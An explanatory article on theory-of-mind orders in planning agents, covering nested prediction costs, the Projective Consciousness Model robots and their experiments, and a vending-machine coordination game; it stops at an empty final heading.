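# Second-order theory of mind in planning agents

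## Orders of theory of mind and planning several steps ahead

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs and preferences to others and to use them to predict what they will do. Psychologists have studied it in people and animals since the 1970s, and since about 1990 computer scientists have built versions of it into programs and robots that plan among other agents. An agent with second-order theory of mind also takes into account that others model someone's mind, often the agent's own.

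An everyday example is two people, Anna and Ben, walking straight at each other in a narrow corridor. Anna expects Ben to keep to his line, so she steps toward the window. Ben expects Anna to keep to hers, so he steps toward the window too. Both predictions were reasonable, but they failed because the other person was also predicting. If Anna had expected Ben to make way for her, she would have walked straight on.

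Honma, Koyama and Kawamura (2015), in *Hesitant avoidance while walking*, reproduced this dance with 17 pairs of walkers wearing motion-capture equipment. The walkers hesitated more when neither knew which way the other would go than when the sides were settled beforehand. Sato, Keck and Cañal-Bruland (2026), in *Quantifying mutual hesitation and identifying kinematic predictors in near-collision avoidance in walking*, also attribute the hesitation to pedestrians misjudging which side the other intends to pass on. But motion capture records only movement, so it cannot show whether the walkers reason as Anna and Ben do or just react to each other's sway.

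### Beliefs, preferences and orders

An agent's belief is the probability it assigns to each possible state of the world, given what it has seen. Its preferences are how much it values each outcome. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it has seen. Hula, Montague and Dayan (2015), in *Monte Carlo Planning Method Estimates Planning Horizons during Interactive Social Exchange*, write the policy as π(a, h), the probability of action a after history h. In a program, all three are stored numbers or procedures, and using these terms implies nothing about whether the program has experiences.

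Attributing beliefs and preferences to an agent is useful because together they produce its policy. Ho, Saxe and Cushman, in *Planning with Theory of Mind*, give the example of Harold, who wants lunch from a Lebanese food truck. He saw it in the north lot this morning, but it has since moved to the south lot without his knowing. His friend Grace can predict that he will walk north, and she can also plan to change where he goes. Suppose Harold uses the south door only on days when the truck is in the south lot. His use of that door then predicts where he will go, but urging him through it would not help, because he would still walk north. Grace has to change his belief, for instance by getting him to look out of the south window. To plan this, she needs to know how her own actions will affect his mind, and a record of correlations may not contain that information.

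The order of an agent's theory of mind is the number of levels of nested minds it models. An order-0 agent models no minds. An order-1 agent models others as order 0, meaning that they have beliefs and preferences but do not think about anyone else's. An order-2 agent models others as up to order 1, so it can represent them as making predictions about someone else.

*How much does it help to know what she knows you know?* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2013) illustrates the three orders with rock-paper-scissors. An order-0 player predicts his opponent's move only from her past moves. If she has mostly played paper, he plays scissors. An order-1 player also considers what she will predict from his past moves. If he has mostly played paper, he expects her to anticipate paper and play scissors, so he plays rock. An order-2 player considers that she may be doing the same kind of reasoning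 about him. If she has mostly played paper, he expects her to realize that he would answer with scissors and to play rock instead, so he plays paper.

The player values each move by its expected score, counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1. In de Weerd and colleagues' worked example, a player thinks his opponent will play rock with probability 0.5, paper with 0.3 and scissors with 0.2. Rock is then worth −0.1 to him, paper 0.3 and scissors −0.2, so at order 0 he plays paper. If he also believes that she expects him to play rock with probability 0.4, paper with 0.5 and scissors with 0.1, the same calculation from her side gives −0.4 for rock, 0.3 for paper and 0.1 for scissors, so he predicts that she will play paper. With 0.9 confidence in that prediction, he should play scissors instead of paper.

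An order-2 agent that models others as "up to order 1" could assume they are exactly order 1 or allow for order 0 as well. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) defines an order-2 agent as one that takes its partner to be exactly order 1. The order-2 player of de Weerd and colleagues holds three predictions at once, one for each order from 0 to 2, and can fall back on a lower-order prediction if the opponent turns out to be simpler.

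### Order is separate from planning horizon

The planning horizon is the number of future steps an agent simulates before it acts. An agent can have a long planning horizon and a low order of theory of mind, or the reverse. The two are easy to confuse because people describe both as thinking further ahead.

| | One step ahead | Several steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **Order 1** | Rock-paper-scissors: "I keep playing paper, so she will play scissors. I play rock." | Crossing a small grid: "It will take the short way through the centre. I plan a three-step route around it." |
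| **Order 2** | Rock-paper-scissors: "She thinks I will answer her paper with scissors, so she will play rock. I play paper." | Bidding with five tokens, each usable once: "Which token does she expect from me now, and what will the ones I keep be worth in later rounds?" |

*Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that varied only the order of theory of mind and kept the planning horizon fixed at three steps. Two simulated agents started in opposite corners of a 3×3 grid and had to swap places. Agents that tried to enter the same cell got permanently stuck there. Without theory of mind, both headed for the centre and got stuck. When one agent modelled the other's beliefs and goals, it predicted the other's move to the centre and went around. Planning ahead had not helped the first pair because neither agent's forecast included where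 the other was trying to go. The demonstration is very small, and it leaves open how two agents with theory of mind would fare, because only one agent in the pair had it.

In Hula and colleagues' model of people playing an investment game, each simulated player has one setting for its level of theory of mind and a separate one for its planning horizon, which can be 0, 2 or 7 rounds.

### The planning loop

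Most planners of this kind run the same loop. The subject (the agent whose planning is being described) imagines a sequence of its own moves. After each imagined move, it predicts the other agent's reply and works out the new situation. When it reaches the planning horizon, it scores the outcome by its own preferences. It does the same for alternative sequences, picks the best one and makes only the first move. Then it observes what the other agent actually does, updates its beliefs and plans again.

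The subject discards the rest of the plan because the later moves depended on predicted replies, and by the next turn the subject has an actual reply to work from.

On the grid, the route through the centre takes two diagonal moves and the shortest detour takes three, so a horizon of three is just long enough for the simulated detour to reach the goal. With a horizon of two, the subject could still foresee the jam, but no safe route would reach the goal before the simulation ended. Pitliya and colleagues also place the other agent's move before the subject's at each step because the two act at the same time, whereas in turn-based games the other agent's reply comes after the subject's move.

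The order of theory of mind determines how the subject predicts the other agent's reply when planning. At order 0, the subject predicts the reply from past frequencies or treats the other as part of the environment. At order 1, it simulates the other's planning loop, using the beliefs and preferences it attributes to the other. At order 2, that simulated loop contains another, in which the simulated other predicts the subject.

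The nesting has to stop at some depth. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), a survey of the field, describes the usual solution, in which the planner uses a fixed guess at a chosen depth, such as equal probability for every move, and passes the result back up one level at a time. According to the survey, each agent in this scheme assumes that the other chooses the best action given its beliefs, and that it reasons more deeply than the other. If two agents both make the second assumption about each other, at least one of them is wrong.

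### One's own procedure or a separate model

To run a loop on someone else's behalf, the subject needs a decision procedure for them, and the easiest one to use is its own. Philosophers call this simulation theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) illustrates it with a chess player who imagines having her opponent's beliefs and goals, works out what to do using her own decision-making, and attributes the result to the opponent. According to the rival view, theory-theory, people predict others from a body of knowledge about how minds work.

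Builders of artificial agents face the same choice. Harbers, van den Bosch and Meyer (2009), in *Modeling agents with a theory of mind*, drew on both views for virtual characters in training systems for work such as firefighting. De Weerd and colleagues chose simulation, so their player predicts the opponent using its own decision function. Pitliya and colleagues keep a separate model of the other agent, with its own beliefs, goals and assumptions about how the world works. This lets the modeling agent represent one that lacks some of its knowledge or has different abilities.

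Simulation needs very little information about the other agent, which makes it a natural way to start with a stranger. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, sets out the principle that a machine without evidence about others should simulate them with its own thinking process. However, the simulating agent attributes to the other any of its own traits that it fails to replace. De Weerd and colleagues warn that slight differences in how the two players value moves can make the prediction wrong, and the simulated players of Hula and colleagues assume that their partners plan exactly as far ahead as they do. A separate model of the other avoids this problem, but someone has to supply its contents or the agent has to learn them. Many designs combine the two approaches, using the same procedure for both agents but separate beliefs and preferences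 for each.

### What the nesting costs

A subject that plans three steps ahead, with five possible moves at each step, has 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 sequences of its own moves to compare. If the other agent replies once after each move, the subject must predict a reply at 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 points, because sequences that begin with the same moves share their early replies. This example assumes that the subject works out every prediction from scratch.

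If the subject uses a fixed guess for the other's replies, it needs no further simulation. At order 1, the subject has to plan for the other at each of the 155 points. If the other also plans three steps, that makes 155 × 125 = 19,375 simulated sequences. At order 2, the simulated other also has to predict the subject at 155 points each time it plans, so the total is 155 × 155 × 125 = 3,003,125.

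Lengthening the horizon adds more sequences at higher orders. A fourth step raises the number of sequences to 487,500 at order 1 and to about 380 million at order 2. With a horizon of one step, order 2 requires only 125 sequences, as many as order 0 requires for three steps. These counts assume that the subject has a single model of the other agent. If it is unsure which of several models fits, it has to repeat the prediction for each.

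Designers therefore simplify the computation. Pitliya and colleagues prune unlikely moves and observations from the tree. Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026), in *What Do You Think I Think?*, update the nested beliefs but skip the full planning problem, which requires the most computation. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drops nesting because the computation it requires grows exponentially with depth, and instead represents everyone's first-order beliefs as a single point in a geometric space.

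In the four competitive games of de Weerd and colleagues, players with first-order or second-order theory of mind clearly beat opponents of lower order, but third-order theory of mind added little. These games were zero-sum and used simulated players, so the result may not carry over to cooperation.

### Three ways to start wrong

The initial belief is what the subject assumes about the other when a simulation starts. Every imagined reply inherits its mistakes.

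The attributed preference, meaning how much the subject believes the other likes something, may be wrong, and the subject then plans for someone who wants something else. A cautious subject starts by considering several possibilities. For example, the players in Hula and colleagues' work begin by assigning equal probability to three types of partner, from greedy to fair-minded.

At order 1, the subject can be wrong about what the other knows of the world. If Grace assumes that Harold has heard about the truck's move, she will wait for him in the wrong car park, even if she knows what he likes for lunch. At order 2, the subject can also be wrong about what the other thinks the subject knows. Callaghan and colleagues had people teach a card-sorting rule to a program. An order-2 version estimated what the teacher believed it had learned, compared that with what it had actually learned, and told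 the teacher about the difference. In a study with 30 participants, this learner received more informative examples than an order-0 learner did. The order-0 learner could also make two statements at a time, so the amount of feedback does not explain the difference.

An agent can also misjudge the other's order, as Anna and Ben did. Mu and colleagues built a version of the corridor for agents that run on a language model. Two agents choose between A and B for 15 rounds, starting from a clash, and earn 5 points each whenever their choices differ. When the agents remembered only the previous round, two order-1 agents scored 0 because each expected the other to switch, so neither did. An order-1 agent with an order-2 partner scored the full 75, but two order-2 agents scored 0. The agents' orders had to differ by one; raising both to order 2 did not help. Matching orders did less harm in a game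 with three options and more randomness in the model's answers, where two order-1 agents averaged 54 points. The researchers made both changes at once, so it is hard to say which one helped.

Wagner, Alon and colleagues (2024) note in *Mind Your Theory* that an agent using too low an order of theory of mind can miss another agent's malice, while one using too high an order in a cooperative task may wrongly come to suspect harm.

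### Authors number the orders differently

The same order number can mean different things in different papers. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) starts counting when a thought is attributed to someone else, so it gives "Bob thinks that Alice thinks X" as an example of first-order theory of mind. *ToMATO* (2025), a test for language models, starts with the thought itself, so what A thinks is first order and what B thinks that A thinks is second order.

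Hula and colleagues and Wagner and colleagues both number their levels from −1, which describes an agent with no model of its partner's mind. Their level 0 therefore corresponds roughly to order 1 here, and their level 1 to order 2. In *Learning Nested Agent Models in an Information Economy*, a 1-level agent knows that other agents exist but knows nothing about their internal workings, so it is order 0 here.

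Terminology also varies. In interactive POMDPs, a mathematical framework for planning under uncertainty among other planners, the depth of nesting is called the strategy level. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (2011) starts at level 0, where an agent treats the other agent's actions as noise in the environment, so the strategy level matches the order of theory of mind. One family of robot models uses "depth of processing" to mean the planning horizon, although the term sounds like it refers to order.

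## Robots that forecast each other's moves and preferences

Some planners simulate another agent that moves, shows emotion and changes its preferences while the planner is still choosing a move. *Modeling the subjective perspective of consciousness* (Rudrauf, Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues, 2021) describes one built for Cozmos, toy robots with wheels and a screen that displays a face. Two Cozmos share a floor with two cubes. Each robot has preferences about the cubes and the other robot, and it moves toward what it likes and away from what it dislikes.

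The planner comes from the Projective Consciousness Model, a theory that consciousness presents the world in three-dimensional perspective from a point of view. The researchers do not claim that the robots are conscious, and the planning method makes sense without the theory.

A computer ran the simulations in advance and the Cozmo robots replayed them, because the program was too slow to run in real time when it looked more than two steps ahead. The results below therefore come from simulated agents, which never had to deal with slipping wheels or blurred camera images.

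### A table of who likes what

Each agent stores its own preferences and its estimate of the other agent's preferences as numbers from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is neutral. These numbers form a table p(a, e), which records how much the agent storing it thinks agent a likes entity e. An entity is either an agent or a cube. In an example from Rudrauf and colleagues, Sally loves a marble and is indifferent to Anne. She thinks Anne is indifferent to her and mildly interested in the marble.

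| In Sally's table | Sally | Anne | Marble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sally's own preferences | – | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Preferences she attributes to Anne | 0.5 | – | 0.6 |

Each cell holds a single number, with no record of how sure Sally is, so she cannot represent that Anne is probably indifferent to her but might be hostile. A more recent paper on related agents, *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026), allows for such doubt by treating others' preferences as hidden variables that the agent has to infer.

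### From preferences to movement

A liked cube is worth more to the subject when it takes up more of its view, and a disliked cube is worse. The model calculates a perceived value μ for each entity:

μ = w·p + (1 − w)·0.5

Here p is the preference, and w is a weight between 0 and 1 that grows with the entity's apparent size and shrinks as the entity moves away from the centre of view. A cube with a preference of 0.9 has a perceived value of 0.7 when w is 0.5 and 0.54 when w is 0.1. For a cube with a preference of 0.1, the same drop in w raises the value from 0.3 to 0.46. Moving away from an entity brings its perceived value closer to neutral, so the subject gains by approaching what it likes and backing away from what it dislikes.

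Apparent size falls with distance. With the published settings, an object squarely facing the subject appears at half its real size from 10 units away and at a quarter from 30. The researchers chose this rule partly because, in one experiment, people's reported fear of a snake fell roughly in inverse proportion to its distance. They assume that liking fades with distance in the same way.

The subject also prefers to see things clearly. Its uncertainty σ about an entity is low when the entity is close and straight ahead, and high when it is far away or behind. The model combines μ and σ into a bell curve Q, centred on μ with a spread set by σ, and compares it with an ideal curve P, which is narrow and close to 1. The cost of the entity in that position is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two curves, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which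 is zero when they are identical. Uncertainty raises the cost even when the subject is next to a cube it likes but has its back turned, so it has a reason to turn round.

### Taking the other agent's side into account

The subject can add the other agent's costs to its own. It works out how the scene would look from the other's position, using the preferences it attributes to the other, and includes the result in a weighted average:

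C(m) = Σₐ Wₐ · (average over entities e ≠ a of D(Qₐₑ ‖ P))

C(m) is the cost of move m, D is the divergence, and Wₐ is the weight the subject gives to the point of view of agent a, which can be the subject itself. The weights add up to 1. Rudrauf and colleagues compare this to a person who holds back from something they want because it would displease an authority figure.

This lets a subject avoid someone it does not dislike. If it believes the other dislikes it, the other's simulated view gets worse whenever the subject appears large in it. The subject can lower this part of the cost by moving away or staying out of the other's sight.

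A separate set of weights controls how far the subject adopts the other's preferences as its own. At each update, the subject's new preference is a weighted average of its old one and the one it attributes to the other. Similarly, a person might come to like a band because a friend they admire likes it. Both sets of weights stay fixed during a run, so a subject never learns to care less about the other's opinion.

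### The forecast loop

These researchers call the planning horizon depth of processing (dp). In the full version of the model, the subject chooses a move as follows:

1. It sets up a simulated other agent, with a copy of its own preference table.
2. It picks a possible path for itself, consisting of dp moves.
3. At each step of the path, it works out which move has the lowest immediate cost for the simulated other and what emotion the other would show. It updates the preferences in the forecast to match and works out everyone's new position.
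4. It calculates its own cost C at each step and averages the results over the dp steps.
5. It repeats this for every available path, makes the first move of the path with the lowest average and then looks at what really happened.

The subject's own moves stay open during the forecast because it is trying to choose them. The rules determine everything the simulated other agent does.

Averaging lets the subject accept an unpleasant step for the sake of a better one later. Suppose that a disliked cube stands between the subject and a liked one. With costs invented for illustration, the choice could look like this:

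| Path | Cost at steps 1, 2, 3 | Average, dp = 1 | Average, dp = 2 | Average, dp = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn away | 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Go around | 3.0, 2.0, 0.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 1.83 |

The subject turns away when the horizon is one or two steps, but takes the detour with a horizon of three, because the forecast then includes the arrival at the liked cube.

The simulated other reacts to the subject by making the move that is best for it right now, without planning ahead. In the earlier example of five possible moves and a three-step horizon, this saves computation by replacing 19,375 simulated sequences with 155 × 5 = 775 comparisons of immediate moves.

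The drawback of this saving is that when both robots run the program, each plans several steps ahead but wrongly assumes that the other does not.

The simulated other also reacts deterministically. If turning left scores 1.00 for it and turning right 1.01, with lower scores being better, the forecast treats the left turn as certain. A small error in the attributed preferences can therefore leave the predicted move unchanged or reverse it. Rudrauf and colleagues call their planning method "naive" for this reason and intended to replace it with methods that allow for incomplete knowledge of others.

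### How deeply the minds are nested

Rudrauf and colleagues attribute second-order theory of mind to a subject that runs the whole forecast. They classify an agent as first-order if it considers another agent's point of view but does not predict that agent's moves, and as second-order if it predicts the moves of first-order agents.

Under the definitions used here, the belief "the other dislikes me" is only first-order, because it attributes to the other a preference about the subject. Theory of mind becomes second-order when the simulated other takes the subject's preferences into account in choosing its own move. The model allows this because the simulated other has a table of the subject's preferences and can give them weight.

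The experiments seem to have made little use of this ability. In the two tests where the subject cares about the other's reaction, the published settings list the simulated other's own weights as "irrelevant", which suggests that the simulated other acted only on its own preferences. The researchers' best-known test, in which one robot exploits another's mistake about where a cube is, requires only that the subject attribute a false belief about the world to the other robot. In their summary of child development, the researchers place attributing such beliefs one level below second-order theory of mind.

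A later paper, *Combining the Projective Consciousness Model and Virtual Humans for Immersive Psychological Research* (Rudrauf, Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues, 2023), changed the numbering. A first-order subject now already predicts the moves of others, whom it assumes to be order 0, so the orders match the ones used here. The group's review of its own work, *The Projective Consciousness Model* (Rudrauf, Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues, 2023), describes both versions as attempts to approximate interactive POMDPs, the framework mentioned earlier for planning among other planners.

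### How a wrong belief gets corrected

The subject learns what the other likes by watching its emotions. An agent's expressed emotion, or valence, is a number v from −1 to 1 that follows directly from the perceived values of the things around it. When the subject sees the other show an emotion, it updates its estimate p of how much the other likes an entity:

p′ = p + c·g(v, p)

g(v, p) = −q + α(q − p) + s(v)

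In these formulas, q is the neutral level of 0.5, α is a setting, and s(v) converts the emotion into a preference between 0 and 1. The certainty c is how clearly the subject sees the other multiplied by how clearly the other sees the entity. If these are 0.8 and 0.5, c is 0.4.

The published value of α is 1. The neutral level then cancels out, g becomes s(v) − p, and the rule simplifies to

p′ = (1 − c)·p + c·s(v)

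The new belief is a weighted average of the old belief and the signal. Suppose the subject thinks the other dislikes it, with an attributed preference of 0.15, when the other is neutral. The other's face is neutral too, so the signal is 0.5. With a certainty of c = 0.4, the belief rises to 0.29, then 0.37, then 0.42. Each update removes 40% of the remaining error, so after n updates a fraction (1 − c)ⁿ of the initial error is left.

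The speed of correction therefore depends on how well the two agents can see. The following figures from the simplified rule show how many updates the subject needs to bring the belief from 0.15 to within 0.05 of neutral.

| Certainty c | Updates needed |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 19 |
| 0.02 | 97 |
| 0 | Never |

Runs in the experiments lasted 70 iterations. If the subject updates once per iteration, a certainty of 0.02 is too low to correct the belief before the run ends. The certainty approaches 0 when the subject turns its back on the other, and at 0 the belief stays at 0.15.

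The equations also imply that the belief moves toward the signal, which need not equal the true preference. The conversion s(v) is steep:

s(v) = 1 / (1 + exp(−25·f(v)))

If f(v) = v, a faint smile of 0.1 signals a preference of 0.92. Rudrauf and colleagues also suggest f(v) = v³, which reduces the effect of weak emotions. The same smile then signals 0.51, and a clearer one of 0.5 signals 0.96. With either function, a subject that watches someone with a moderate preference of 0.7 for long enough can end up with a belief quite far from that value. The rule works best in the neutral case, where the signal exactly matches the preference.

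An agent also has only one expression for everything it sees. If the other agent is delighted by a cube and the subject is standing beside the cube, the subject will attribute some of that delight to its own presence. The certainty term limits this error by giving more weight to whatever the other agent is facing, but it cannot distinguish between two things in the same direction.

Finally, the rule depends on agents showing what they feel, as they always do in the robot model. The researchers' 2023 review reports new simulations in which agents choose their expressions as well as their moves. In one, an agent smiled at another it disliked because it took the other's feelings into account. The second agent believed the smile was sincere and came closer, which made the first very uncomfortable. The second agent moved away only when the researchers made it sensitive to involuntary signs such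 as pallor and sweating.

### Two ways a forecast can preserve an error

The subject corrects its beliefs between moves by watching the other agent's face. During the forecast it gets no new evidence, and the equations imply two ways its errors can survive or spread. Both are deductions from the model that the experiments did not test.

The subject simulates the other agent using a copy of its own preference table. The row for the other contains the preferences that the subject attributes to it, so any mistake there carries into the forecast. The row for the subject contains the subject's actual preferences, so the simulated other is always right about what the subject likes, even if the real one is wrong. The virtual-human paper states that a full second-order model would store a separate estimate of what the other thinks each agent likes, and that the researchers simplify this by using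 the subject's own estimate instead.

A subject built this way cannot plan around another agent that is wrong about the subject's preferences. In one of the experiments below, the subject dislikes the other, with a preference of 0.1, but the other thinks the subject is neutral, at 0.5. The simulated other uses 0.1 instead of 0.5. This probably did no harm in that experiment, because the simulated other seems to have ignored the subject's preferences, but it would matter if the other's moves depended on them. The limitation applies only to preferences, because the subject can store separate beliefs about where things are and so can represent the other as mistaken about a cube's location.

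*The Theory of Mind Utility* (2026), a formal account of how people reason about minds, cites evidence that people also start from their own perspective when they take someone else's, and then adjust too little. Its procedure for estimating how one's own beliefs look to another person also starts from one's own perspective. The robots do not adjust the copied row at all when they set up the simulated other.

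The other source of error is that the subject imagines emotions based on its own belief, then uses them to update that belief. These emotions contain no outside information, so they cannot correct the belief. Suppose again that the subject wrongly attributes a preference of 0.15, and that it imagines the other looking at it and nothing else. The subject's table makes the simulated other show displeasure, which the subject treats as evidence and uses to update the forecast. If the imagined emotion is −0.3 and the certainty is 0.4, the version with f(v) = v lowers the attributed preference from 0.15 to 0.09. With f(v) = v³ it rises to about 0.22, still well below the true value of 0.5.

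Real observations can undo this after the move, but the pseudo-code carries the predicted state into the next cycle and corrects only what the agent can see. Rudrauf and colleagues note that an agent keeps its beliefs and predictions about anything that happens behind it, even when they are wrong. An imagined frown could therefore become a lasting belief if the agent does not look at the other agent's real face.

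### The four experiments

The researchers tested the model in four situations, each with two agents and two cubes. They ran 100 trials of 70 iterations each for every condition, varying the starting positions, and compared the agents' average behaviour over the last ten iterations.

| Test | dp | Does the subject forecast the other's moves? | What differed between conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 1, 2 or 3 | No | The planning horizon |
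| Joint attention | 3 | Only in one condition | Forecasting, and influence on the subject's preferences |
| Feeling disliked | 3 | Yes | The weight of the other's reaction, and the belief that it is always watching |
| Switched cubes | 3 | Yes | Whether the other saw the cubes change places |

In the obstacle scenario, the subject started in front of a cube it disliked (0.1), with a cube it liked (0.75) behind that one. It paid no attention to the other agent. As dp increased from 1 to 3, the subject ended up closer to the liked cube and faced it more directly, and its average cost fell. In the runs that the robots replayed, the subject with dp = 2 fled from the disliked cube, while the subject with dp = 3 went around it. At dp = 3, the cost rose as the subject passed the disliked cube, then fell.

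The researchers report t-values and extremely small p-values, but simulated trials are easy to run, and with enough of them almost any difference becomes significant. The t-values are more informative when converted into the share of variation between trials that the conditions account for. By that calculation, dp accounts for about 64% of the variation in final cost and 36% in final distance from the liked cube. Starting positions and other differences between trials therefore still mattered a good deal to where the subject finished.

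**Joint attention.** The subject preferred cube 2 (0.9, against 0.3 for cube 1) and correctly believed that the other agent liked cube 1 (0.9) and was neutral about cube 2. The subject stayed with cube 2 in the condition where it ignored the other agent, but moved to cube 1 when the other agent's preferences influenced its own, so both ended up looking at the same cube.

The second condition switched on both forecasting and the influence setting, so the test does not show that the subject needed to forecast. The influence setting alone may explain the result. It moves the subject's preferences about 7% of the way toward the other's at each update. If the attributed preferences stay the same, cube 1 overtakes cube 2 in the subject's preferences after 13 updates.

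The researchers designed this test as a toy model of social anxiety, in which a robot wrongly thinks another agent dislikes it. The robot liked cube 1 (0.9) and was neutral about the other agent. The other agent liked cube 2 (0.9) and was neutral about the robot (0.5), but the robot estimated that agent's preference for it at 0.15.

The paper's text says that in the first condition the subject does not believe that it is disliked. However, the published settings give this belief the same value, 0.15, in all three conditions. The conditions differ in how much the belief counts. In the first, the other's point of view has no weight in the subject's choices. In the second, it has 12.5 times the weight of the subject's own, or about 93% of the total. The third keeps this weight and adds the belief that the other is always watching. Whenever the subject imagines the other's point of view, it imagines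 the other facing it, even if the other is actually looking elsewhere.

The subject approached its preferred cube less in each successive condition. In the second condition it could still reach the cube, and in the replayed run it took a detour to stay out of the other's direct view. In the third it fled without reaching the cube. When the other always seems to be watching, stepping out of its line of sight no longer lowers the cost, so the subject can only move farther away. By the same calculation as before, the three conditions account for about 65% of the variation in the subject's final distance from the cube.

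The same false belief, a mistaken number, had no effect on the subject's choices when it had no weight and led to a detour when it had a heavy weight. It kept the subject from the cube altogether only in combination with a second false belief, about what the other was looking at.

The update rule may explain why the subject did not find out that the other was neutral. To correct its belief, the subject has to see the other's face while the other is looking at it, and it spends the run avoiding this. Fleeing keeps its certainty close to zero and preserves the belief that made it flee. But the researchers did not report how the attributed preference changed over the 70 iterations, so it may have recovered in some runs. They suggest studying the ability to update beliefs as a factor that could ease or worsen social anxiety. They did not fit the model to data from people, so it shows one way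 such avoidance could arise, but not that it arises this way in patients.

**The switched cubes.** The last experiment adapts the Sally–Anne test, in which a child must say where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away. Both agents liked cube 2 (0.7), were neutral about cube 1, and could tell the cubes apart only by position. The subject disliked the other agent (0.1) and believed that agent disliked it just as much, but the other agent was neutral toward the subject. The other agent's point of view had six times the weight of the subject's own.

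In the first 30 iterations, the subject predicted that the other agent would go to cube 2 and stayed away. The researchers then swapped the cubes and returned both agents to their starting positions. When both agents had watched the swap, the subject again expected the other to go to cube 2 and avoided it. In the other condition, the researchers turned the other agent around so that it missed the swap. The subject saw this and updated its own belief about where cube 2 was, but left the other's simulated belief unchanged. It predicted that the other would go to the wrong cube and went to cube 2 itself.

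Whether the other robot saw the swap accounts for about 94% of the variation in the subject's final distance from cube 2, far more than dp did in the obstacle test. The subject exploited the other robot's mistake with the same forecast, not a special rule. It ran the forecast with an outdated position in the other robot's simulated beliefs and found the path to cube 2 clear.

In one condition of this test, the subject got the cube because it was right about what the other robot had seen. In the other condition it stayed away, probably in part because it wrongly believed that the other robot disliked it, although its own dislike of the other robot would have had a similar effect. To separate the two effects, the experiment would have needed a run with the attributed preference set to its true value of 0.5.

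### Planning horizon and wrong beliefs

The experiments varied dp only in the obstacle test, where the subject did not predict anyone. In the tests with a mistaken belief about the other, dp was always 3, so the experiments do not show whether looking further ahead makes such a mistake more or less harmful.

Under these equations, a longer horizon could help or hurt the subject. It helps the subject find detours, like the one that got it to its cube in spite of feeling disliked. But it also adds steps in which the wrong preferences determine what the simulated other does, and in which imagined emotions can reinforce those preferences. Repeating the test of feeling disliked with dp set to 1, 2 and 3 would begin to test this. Researchers have studied the question more directly in board games, where a program can search to different depths with a wrong model of its opponent.

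The robots learn about each other's preferences from facial expressions and from which way the other is facing, but not from where it goes. If one robot keeps approaching a second with a blank face, the second does not conclude that the first likes it. The 2023 virtual humans do use approach and avoidance as evidence. When another agent's behaviour differs too much from the forecast, they rerun the simulation with different assumptions about its preferences and its order of theory of mind, and keep the assumptions that best explain what it did.

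## Two agents choosing between two vending machines

Two agents want coffee at a petrol station with two vending machines, one at each end of a small building. Both prefer the same machine, but each would rather not run into the other. Rudrauf and colleagues designed this game for their virtual humans, animated characters that run an extended version of the robots' planner. The subject's best choice depends on whether the other agent is making predictions of its own, which the subject could ignore in the robot tests and still plan well. A subject that guesses wrong in this game can find out and try again.

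### The rules

The agents start on opposite sides of the building. Sliding doors stand open long enough for them to see each other, then close. After that, neither can see where the other is going until it reaches a machine. If they choose the same machine, they meet there. An agent that finds itself alone can work out that the other went to the opposite end. Both machines are equally far away, because in this model a nearer machine looks bigger and would attract the agents more.

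On the scale from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral, both agents rate machine 1 at 0.6, machine 2 at 0.55 and each other at 0.01. The machines are only mildly attractive and differ by 0.05, whereas the other agent is 0.49 below neutral. Avoiding company therefore matters much more than getting the better coffee. For the subject, the four possible outcomes rank as follows, from best to worst:

1. Alone at machine 1
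2. Alone at machine 2
3. With the other agent at machine 1
4. With the other agent at machine 2

Each agent has correct beliefs about the other's preferences and gives no weight to the other's feelings. Agents with different orders of theory of mind therefore differ only in how they predict the other's move.

The agents choose their paths as in the robot model, but the published settings for the game omit the value of dp, the planning horizon, and the experiment does not vary it. The forecast presumably has to reach as far as the machines, because a subject that looked only a step or two ahead would not foresee a meeting to avoid.

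### Where each order goes

An order-0 agent does not predict what the other agent will do, so it goes to machine 1. An order-1 agent assumes the other is order 0, expects it at machine 1, and goes to machine 2. An order-2 agent that assumes the other is order 1 expects it at machine 2, so it goes to machine 1, as an order-0 agent would.

An agent capable of order 2 can also assume the other agent is order 0, in which case it goes to machine 2, as an order-1 agent would. Its first move therefore depends on its starting assumption as well as its ability, so Rudrauf and colleagues list it twice. The agents play two trials. The other agent keeps the same order in both, while a subject capable of order 2 can change its assumption after the first. The numbers in brackets are the ranks above.

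| Subject | Against an order-0 agent | Against an order-1 agent |
|---|---|---|
| Order 0 | Meets it at machine 1 (3) both times | Alone at machine 1 (1) both times |
| Order 1 | Alone at machine 2 (2) both times | Meets it at machine 2 (4) both times |
| Order 2, first assumes order 0 | Alone at machine 2 (2) both times | Meets it at machine 2 (4), then alone at machine 1 (1) |
| Order 2, first assumes order 1 | Meets it at machine 1 (3), then alone at machine 2 (2) | Alone at machine 1 (1) both times |

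The order-1 subject never gets the better machine to itself, because it leaves that machine to an order-0 agent and collides with another order-1 agent. The order-0 subject gets the best possible result against an order-1 agent without predicting anything, because the order-1 agent leaves the better machine to it.

Two order-1 agents meet at machine 2 in both trials. Each is surprised to find the other there, but an order-1 agent can only model others as order 0, so it cannot switch to a different order.

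The four rows all differ, so an experimenter can identify a subject's row by watching the subject play against both kinds of agent. Watching play against only one kind is not enough, because the second and third rows look the same against an order-0 agent, and the first and fourth look the same against an order-1 agent.

The simulated agents behaved as the table predicts. Their costs and facial expressions also followed the ranks, so the subject looked happy alone at machine 1 and unhappy when it had company at machine 2. The researchers had worked out the table in advance from how a person following the rules should act, so the match shows that the planner carries out this reasoning correctly. It provides little evidence about whether people reason this way.

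### Two meanings of "second order"

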